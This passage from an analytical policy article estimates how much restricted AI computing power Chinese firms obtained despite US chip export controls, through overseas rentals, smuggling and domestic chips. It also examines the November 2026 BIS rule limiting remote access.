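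Tencent's deal is a little smaller than the figures quoted earlier suggest. The Financial Times, as quoted by Zuhair in *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, reported that Tencent has access through a third party to "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 chips. Only some of the 15,000 are B200s. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, Datasection bought 5,000 B200s and separately planned 10,000 of the newer B300s in Sydney.

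According to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the 5,000 B200s cost $272 million and the three-year contract to rent them is worth $406 million, or about $3.10 per chip per hour if the customer pays around the clock. The rent is about one and a half times the price of the hardware, but it also covers electricity, staff and a building, which an owner would have to pay for too. If these figures are right, renting costs a large company only moderately more than buying. An analyst at Bernstein Research expected Chinese firms to keep renting after they could buy H200s at home, because the chips abroad are better.

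ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest of these deals, with a company called Aolani. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that investors set up Aolani in late 2023 and that it has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Before the new deal, Aolani owned hardware worth only about $100 million, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), so it was planning to grow about 25-fold, largely to serve one Chinese customer. Nvidia had no objection. Aolani stressed that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. Its legal position depends on this, because a sale to ByteDance's own subsidiary would have needed a license.

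We cannot count all 36,000 chips as moved abroad because of the export controls. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and said it would use the cluster for research abroad and for customers worldwide. It would have needed some computing power in the region anyway. But it also reportedly planned to spend $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell them in China, so ByteDance wanted far more chips there than it could get.

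ByteDance's connection with the American cloud company Oracle is less clear. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that Oracle planned to lease data centers on the Indonesian island of Batam from DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest customer is ByteDance. But Oracle was to be the only tenant at that site, and renting from the same company does not show that ByteDance is Oracle's customer.

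DayOne also runs a campus in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the campus holds 584,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), several times as much as the three deals in the table combined. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The known deals may therefore be a small part of the total, which the next section estimates.

### Taking the data to the chips

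A Chinese company that trains a model abroad has to get its data there and bring the model back. Huang and Lin report that in March 2025, four engineers from one unnamed Chinese developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data center. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had about 2,400, roughly as many as INF Tech used.

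The engineers flew with the data because they expected an internet transfer to take months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes takes about 74 days. A line ten times as fast would cut this to about a week, so a company that regularly rents computing power abroad could pay for a faster connection instead. Before the flight, the team spent more than eight weeks in China adjusting its data and training program, because changing much would be hard once the data had left. The finished model was small enough to bring home easily, and the engineers returned with a few hundred gigabytes.

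The company also worked to avoid attention. In 2024 it rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data center asked it to use a Malaysian company instead. It registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. The engineers split the drives between four suitcases to make customs officers less suspicious. The trip did not appear to break any law, though Malaysia's government later said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

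These precautions suggest that stricter checks by sellers can make a legal route harder to use. The checks did not stop this customer, who got past them in a few weeks by registering a new company.

Chinese law limits what firms can do with chips rented abroad. Private data on people in China cannot leave the country, according to Tom's Hardware, so a company that wants to adapt a model using its Chinese customers' data has to do that work in China. Many firms now train the base model on Nvidia chips abroad, then bring it back to China to adapt it and run it for users there, increasingly on chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. The export controls therefore have more effect on work that uses Chinese personal data, because firms cannot do that work on rented chips abroad.

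### Pressure from Beijing

China's government has also banned foreign AI chips, including Nvidia's, from data centers that receive state funding. When the US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Chinese authorities asked big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times.

Beijing was then slow to let the chips in. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 it approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s only that summer, about 10,000 each, and Beijing still limited the chips' use inside China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Those deliveries were about 5% of the approved number, and fewer chips than ByteDance alone planned to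 use at Aolani.

Since early 2026, some Chinese firms have probably rented chips abroad because their own government made it hard to buy them. The American ban on Blackwell sales is also a cause, since the best chips are available only abroad, and the two causes are hard to separate. A leakage rate calculated by attributing every new rental in 2026 to the American rules would therefore be too high.

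Renting computing power abroad also undermines Beijing's effort to build up domestic chip makers, because a ByteDance team that trains models in Malaysia is not buying chips from Huawei.

### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

The 2023 headquarters requirement was meant to keep Chinese firms from buying advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad, but it may have stopped working for about a year because of where BIS had put it in the regulations.

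Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dated May 31, 2026, explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the existing license requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section, as part of a worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but it did not say clearly that the older requirement in the same section still applied. Some sellers apparently concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips without a license.

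*The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a person in the chip supply chain estimated that subsidiaries of Chinese firms had bought hundreds of thousands of chips. If the estimate is right, this route supplied far more chips than the three rental deals above combined. But it comes from one unnamed person, and Nvidia said that the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter setting out the license requirement. Nvidia makes most of the chips in question, so either it sold far fewer this way than the estimate implies, or its distributors did not follow the letter.

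BIS said in the guidance that the requirement had applied all along, but it did not try to recover the chips. Data center operators who otherwise follow the rules may keep using and servicing the chips they have "until further notice". The guidance therefore affects new purchases, while any chips bought during the gap still provide computing power.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed to a related gap in the guidance. Chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer have to do extra checks to ensure that the advanced chips they make are not for Chinese shell companies. A Chinese firm could use this gap to have its own chip designs made abroad instead of buying from Nvidia.

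### Smuggling

Smugglers have supplied the firms that could not or would not rent computing power. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an early order by an electric appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers, each with eight H100s. The order cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server.

The largest criminal case so far involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to break export laws. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US attorney alleged that the defendants diverted "massive quantities of servers" to customers in China. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it cooperated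 with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and passed them on, according to a summary of the indictment by Converge Digest, a networking news site. The company ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and US officials with false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers. The dummies would have made a count of the machines in a warehouse look correct. Prosecutors say that about $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

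Those weeks came just after the H20 curb, so buyers may have turned to smugglers when they lost their last legal Nvidia chip. But around the same time, people in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder, partly because of US pressure, and that this was pushing firms to rent computing power abroad. Both accounts could be true, since a well-organized network might have kept going while smaller traders gave up.

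The indictment does not name the buyer or its customers. According to The Star's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter who identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company with links to Thailand's national AI program, and Alibaba as one of the end customers. Alibaba denies this. Martin Cid Magazine's *Alibaba named in $2.5 billion Nvidia chip pipeline routed through Thailand* reports that the company told Reuters it has no business ties with Supermicro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

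Prosecutors brought a second case within two weeks, against two Americans and a Hong Kong national accused of conspiring to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that its own checks had worked in this case and that the would-be smugglers never got chips from it.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, acquired about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and US officials are investigating whether some went on to China. Nvidia says that it found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports that former US officials argued Megaspeed's links to China should have ruled out the sales. Megaspeed also rents out chips. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that documents reviewed by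 Bloomberg show Alibaba using Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, by way of a Singapore shell company that Alibaba ultimately owns. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, this was legal at the time. The same operator could both send chips to China and rent them to Chinese customers abroad, and an outsider would have to find the chips to know which route a customer was using.

Trade records show only a small part of this. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the value of the purchases in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger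 contracts with little-known suppliers. They paid about $30,000 per chip, which does not seem to include a huge premium.

In the summer of 2026, US officials began to study chip smuggling and remote rental together. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American systems, and a White House official accused the company of using banned chips, some of them remotely through Thailand. The Next Web reports that BIS's enforcement staff then began one list of countries through which smugglers move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was unusual because BIS could not yet clearly forbid remote use.

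By early November, Nvidia itself was limiting overseas cloud rentals to Chinese firms. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese use, while the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to $2.8 million. The price rise could have other causes, but it fits the earlier example in which firms bid up the price of smuggled chips once foreign data centers had no more room.

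## How much of the restricted computing power came back through other routes?

Chinese firms recovered much of the computing power that the chip controls blocked, though probably not all of it. A more exact estimate is difficult because smugglers do not report their sales and cloud providers do not disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the fullest count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in April 2026. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated how much computing power Chinese firms had obtained through each route, in H100-equivalents (H100e).

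| Route | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

On these figures, smuggling and remote access together supplied about three times as much computing power as legal purchases of foreign chips.

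The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. That conversion understates how useful the chips are to a company that mainly runs trained models.

The domestic figure, by contrast, is probably too high. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents, and Zakaria had to rely on the chips' official speeds. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

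Remote access is the largest entry, but its estimate has the weakest support. Zakaria could not count these chips, so he estimated their number with a Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each known foreign cluster a range of possible sizes, added ranges for other data centers in America, Europe and Asia, and included a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The simulation picked a random value from every range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times to get a median and a spread. The spread reflects only how wide the chosen ranges were, and the result will be wrong if the multiplier is badly wrong.

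The biggest variable in the simulation is a cluster in Johor that Zakaria attributes to ByteDance and Oracle. The relationship between the two companies is hard to establish from public records. His figure also includes clusters that Chinese firms built abroad for themselves, so some of the computing power may be owned rather than rented. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

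The smuggling figure could easily be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of which comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved either case in court.

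Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It assumed about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. As a check, it made a second estimate from the number of resellers in China and the volume each one handles. This gave 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases. Customs records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

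### Cross-checks on the total

In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China has acquired from the computing its AI systems use. He estimated that serving users takes 237,000 H100e running nonstop. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divided by 55% and got about 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, for a minimum of roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or between jobs, which raised his estimate to 2.8 million.

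The match between the two estimates is weak evidence, even though the analysts did not compare notes until they had finished. Corvino's total is 5.6 million H100e if 10% of the chips are working and 1.9 million if 30% are. The lower figure is close to what Zakaria counted inside China alone, so Corvino's method cannot show whether Chinese firms use a million H100e abroad or almost none. He also seems to count some idle time twice, once in the 55% and again in the 20%. Dividing the average workload directly by 20% would give only about 1.4 million.

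A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the speaker meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It would be about 0.8 million if the speaker meant 8-bit operations.

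In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) tried to set upper and lower bounds on the computing power China rents from chips abroad. For the upper bound, King began with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business left 16 million, and removing what the leading American AI labs use left 11 million. After sorting through the remaining buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from reports of what Chinese companies rent or plan to rent.

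The upper bound is a limit on supply and is weak evidence of Chinese use. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. Before the government announced its November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected about one million H100e for the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch*). Zakaria had already reached a million in April, so he may have included capacity that was not yet running.

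### Why the percentages differ

Published claims about renting range from a few percent to more than 80%, often because the writers divide by different things. Zakaria's 1,026,000 H100e can produce any of these figures:

| Compared with | Base (H100e) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power available to Chinese firms | 2.84 million | 36% |
| Chips inside China | 1.82 million | 56% |
| Chips inside China, leaving out smuggled ones | 1.36 million | 75% |
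| World total | 20 million | 5% |

The first row gives a share, and the next two give an increase. An analyst at the research firm Hutong told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, comparable with the 36%. King writes that renting could be raising China's computing power by over 60%. King's numerator is smaller than Zakaria's, although 60% is twice the analyst's 30%. For 670,000 to be a 60% increase, the base has to be about 1.1 million.

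That base is close to the figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from all Chinese makers except Huawei. With everything in Zakaria's table included, China's share of the world total would be about 14%.

The share of computing power attributed to smuggling also depends on whether the total includes chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly a third of China's computing power, but its total leaves out chips abroad. The same 660,000 is 22% of the total in Zakaria's table, which includes them.

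### A leakage rate for the chip controls

The leakage rate depends first on how much computing power the controls removed from the legal route. In Zakaria's figures, about 63,000 H100e of the legal purchases came before October 2022, so Chinese firms bought about 400,000 under the controls, mostly as weakened chips. Nobody knows how much they would have bought without the controls. The table below uses three assumptions, equal to 7.5%, 15% and 25% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

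The total also depends on what we count as displaced. Both counts include all of the smuggling, since a firm has little reason to smuggle a chip it can buy legally. The narrow count also includes half of the remote access but no domestic chips, on the assumption that ByteDance and others would have needed foreign data centers and Beijing would have supported Huawei anyway. It comes to about 965,000 H100e. The broad count includes all of the remote access and half of the domestic chips, for a total of 1.93 million.

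| Purchases without the controls | Removed by the controls | Leakage rate, narrow count | Leakage rate, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 88% | 175% |
| 3 million | 2.6 million | 37% | 74% |
| 5 million | 4.6 million | 21% | 42% |

We can set aside the 175%. It would mean that Chinese firms ended up with more computing power because it became harder to get.

The whole first row looks doubtful as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. It is hard to believe that all companies in China together would have bought less than that over three years of free trade. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has considered a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026 alone. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so the second row may also be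 low.

The rate therefore seems more likely to be between about 20% and 75% than near 100%, but errors in the underlying data could still change it a lot. In the second row, the narrow count gives 37%. Using the low ends of Zakaria's ranges for smuggling and remote access lowers this to 19%, and using the high ends raises it to 86%.

At 37%, the controls would have reduced Chinese firms' computing power by about 1.6 million H100e, to a little under two-thirds of what they would otherwise have had. In that case, only about half of the displaced computing power moved to the cloud layer. The rest came through smuggling, which the chip rules already covered.

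These rates are for early 2026, and the displaced amount was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Chip sales to the rest of the world were also growing, so the amount Chinese firms would have bought legally without the restrictions was probably growing too. The leakage rate therefore may not have risen.

### What the other routes cost

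The prices of smuggled chips are a second kind of evidence, because Chinese firms would not pay much extra for them if they could easily replace the chips they were not allowed to buy.

Through 2025 the extra cost of smuggled chips was moderate. Epoch AI notes that they could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In 2026 the markup on a B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rose far above that range. The table compares Chinese prices with an American factory price of about $550,000.

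| Date in 2026 | Price in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan (about $0.8–1.0 million) | 1.4–1.8 |
| June | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | 2 |
| September | Over 15 million yuan (about $2.1 million) | 3.8 |
| October | Over 17 million yuan (about $2.3 million) | 4.3 |
| December | $3 million | 5.5 |

The American price and most of the Chinese ones come from *倒卖B300* (2026), a report by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). The June price comes from 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), which puts the American price at $400,000 and would make every multiple higher. The December price comes from a South China Morning Post report, relayed by 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found prices of up to $3.4 million in late November.

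These are asking prices, and few of the people quoting them seem to have a server. Caijing's reporter followed a reseller who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had a thousand B300 servers in stock. The reseller went to a hotel where the servers' owners were supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people outside, all middlemen like himself. Two months later he had not closed a deal. By December, resellers in the city said B300 servers had long been sold out and buyers had to settle for older chips.

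Servers normally lose value as they age, but James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers were turning to gaming cards. James linked the rise to a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs, so American rules on chip sales were not the only cause.

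Renting chips was much cheaper than buying a smuggled server, for anyone who could rent. In the United States, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October. Renting eight of them around the clock at that price costs about $500,000 a year. A firm that pays $3 million for a smuggled server could have rented the same chips at the American price for six years, with electricity and maintenance included. It would buy the server only if it could not rent enough chips or needed them on its own premises.

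By contrast, rental prices inside China rose nearly 10% between mid-November and early December. If Chinese customers could still have rented freely abroad, they would have had little reason to pay more at home.

Only the last few buyers pay the black-market price, and most of China's foreign computing power cost far less than five times the American price. Tencent's reported contract works out to about $3 per chip per hour. So the controls probably raised costs only moderately for a big company with a long lease, and far more for a smaller one that needed chips in late 2026.

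Domestic chips fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e including the building and power supply. A smuggled B300 server at $3 million costs $150,000 per H100e, if each of its chips counts for about 2.5 H100e, as a B200 does. At those prices a firm should prefer Huawei even if its chips deliver only two-thirds of their specified performance. Large Chinese companies have begun to shift their 2027 budgets to domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites, but they may have trouble getting them. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year.

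### Can Chinese firms train on chips abroad?

Zakaria doubts that the million H100e abroad are much use for training large models, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. If he is right, the controls limited training more than the totals indicate. A reader replied that latency should not be a barrier and that China's limits on exporting user data were the more likely obstacle.

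Latency does little to hinder a firm that trains a model on a single cluster abroad. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but the engineer who started the run does not need a fast link to the chips. A signal takes at least 40 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Johor and back, which hardly matters to someone checking on a run that lasts weeks. Latency would be a serious problem if a firm tried to spread one run over many small clusters in different countries, and some of the remote capacity may be scattered in this way.

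Chinese firms also behave as if training abroad works. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved capacity there for five to seven years. Moonshot looked at European data centers mainly for running models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The data rules mainly limit the later work of adapting a model for Chinese customers.

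A single training run can also need much less computing power than the national total. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia could do the same computation in about three weeks, if each is 2.5 times as fast as an H800. Corvino suspects that Chinese labs understate their figures and adds 50%, which would raise the time to a month. Newer models need more, and labs spend a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run. Still, one medium-sized rental was enough to repeat the training of a model that had been among China's best about a year earlier. A control meant to prevent that kind of run would have failed at almost any leakage rate.

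### Shortages and the gap in models

Chinese firms were nevertheless short of computing power. The 2.84 million H100e in Zakaria's table had to serve every Chinese AI lab as well as shopping sites, video apps and state surveillance. OpenAI and Anthropic together were using slightly more than that at the end of 2025.

When firms expected to lose access to rented chips, they reacted as though they had little computing power to spare. In early November, before the new rule, they were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). After BIS announced the rule, Tencent's president said a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centers. Executives have an interest in blaming Washington for delays, but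 these two were speaking to investors, who do not welcome such news.

The Chinese government is responsible for some of the shortage. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Chinese authorities withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. That is more computing power than Chinese firms had legally bought from foreign makers since 2020. The Institute for Progress estimated that with H200s, Chinese labs could build supercomputers about as good as the top American ones at roughly 50% higher cost, a much smaller increase than they face on the black market.

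It is less clear whether the shortage of chips affects training or running models more. Corvino suggests that China may have plenty of capacity for running models but too few of the best chips for training them. Moonshot, however, searched in Europe mostly for chips to run its models. The answer may differ between companies. Tencent and Alibaba have large data centers of their own, while a start-up that suddenly gains users has to rent more chips, possibly from a rival.

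The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the gap in computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored nearly as well as the latest American systems in the summer of 2026, although OpenAI alone had more than half as much computing power as all of China. Possible reasons include rented and smuggled chips, more efficient training methods, and distillation from American models. The revenue gap is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free open-weight models explain part of that, but a firm that cannot get enough chips also has to limit how many customers it serves.

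## Does the November 2026 US rule stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad?

The rule will probably stop most large new rentals abroad, because the data center operators that offer them need Nvidia's next chips and will not want to lose their supply. It does not cover rentals inside the United States and allows small rentals anywhere, and operators that already own all the chips they need have less reason to comply. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and existing services have until February 2027 to comply, so we can see how companies are reacting but not yet how much computing power Chinese firms will lose.

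Chinese firms could lose a large share of their computing power under the rule. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied 36% of it in the spring of 2026. The rule could directly take away at most that much, since some of the remotely accessed chips are in America.

### How the rule works

The new rule narrows but does not fully overturn the long-held view of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule regulates the chips instead of the rental. A company that sends advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if it knows the center will supply a lot of computing power to a firm from China or another country in Group D:5, or from Macau.

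This end-use control applies to data centers in any country, because it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as covering data centers in embargoed countries. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator in Japan cannot avoid it by renting to a Singapore reseller that passes the capacity on to a Shanghai company.

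The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the sale, and awareness of a high probability counts as "knowledge". The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A supplier that investigates properly but is deceived may still lack "knowledge", in which case the sale needs no license under this control.

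The rule applies only if the computing power exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), either at one data center or across several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If linked data centers were not counted together, an operator could split one large cluster among several buildings and stay below the threshold in each. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, because it still covers the chips inside.

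Suppose a data center in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese customers and switches to a Chinese customer a year later. The seller did nothing wrong, but the data center now needs its own license. BIS can require this because export law treats some changes of use within a foreign country as "transfers" and regulates them much like shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

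Data centers already supplying Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions", which means it might not be able to buy more American chips. This is a serious threat to companies that plan to expand, but less so to those content to rent out their current chips until they wear out.

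BIS will decide on license applications case by case, whereas in 2023, when it extended the controls to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, it said it would normally refuse licenses. The new rule is therefore not a ban on renting, and its effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt because BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. This exemption could matter a great deal because ByteDance and Alibaba are among the largest operators of such systems and also train some of China's best language models. The same chips can do both jobs, and a data center's billing records do not show whether the customer was ranking videos or training a chatbot. To enforce the exemption's limits, BIS would need the data center operator to know what its customer is running, or have to take the customer's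 word for it.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

The two controls apply separately. Microsoft could get chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license under the destination control, but its supplier would need one under the end-use control if the supplier knew that Microsoft would rent a large block of them to ByteDance. A local operator such as Indosat, the Indonesian company that served INF Tech, needs a license even if all its customers are Indonesian.

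The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers is not a restricted data-center chip. This limits another way for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, which is to design their own and have them made abroad.

### How many chips fit under the threshold?

We convert the threshold into a number of chips by dividing 12,000,000 by the total processing performance (TPP) of one chip. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. An H100's TPP is 1,979 trillion operations × 8 bits = 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96, so a customer can rent 757 H100s and stay below the threshold.

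| Chip | Operations a second (trillions) | Bits | TPP of one chip | Most chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |

The figures for Blackwell chips are for the versions used in the usual eight-chip servers, and other versions are slightly faster. The limit is equivalent to 94 eight-chip servers of H100s, 41 of B200s or 27 of B300s.

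The B300 reaches the limit sooner because Nvidia designed it to do 4-bit arithmetic especially fast. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. Most training needs longer numbers, and a B300 processes those no faster than a B200. A customer who wants to train a model while staying below the limit can therefore get about 50% more useful computing power by renting B200s instead of B300s.

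All the large deals described earlier were far above the threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are B200s, they come to about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s come to about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold.

An earlier BIS rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was more permissive. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes an exception in it that would have let a single buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips each year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, and the buyer could have added the same amount again the next year. The new threshold applies to the capacity a data center supplies, so the limit does not increase each year.

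Under the limit, a company could still train a specialized model or adapt an open-weight one, but it would train models too slowly to keep up with the best American labs. Repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3 model would take about five months on 757 H100s, compared with about three weeks on INF Tech's chips.

### The weeks before the rule

Nvidia began to restrict these rentals before the government did. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia was requiring cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that this applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff passed on the condition verbally, so there may be no document for outsiders to check. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

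A cap on the Chinese share of a provider's business does not limit how many chips Chinese firms can rent in total. A provider with a million chips could rent 490,000 of them to Chinese customers. The cap is much harder for a small provider built around a single customer to meet. To rent 36,000 chips to ByteDance, as Aolani planned, such a provider would have to find other customers for about 37,500 more. Chinese firms were therefore likely to move to larger providers with many Western customers.

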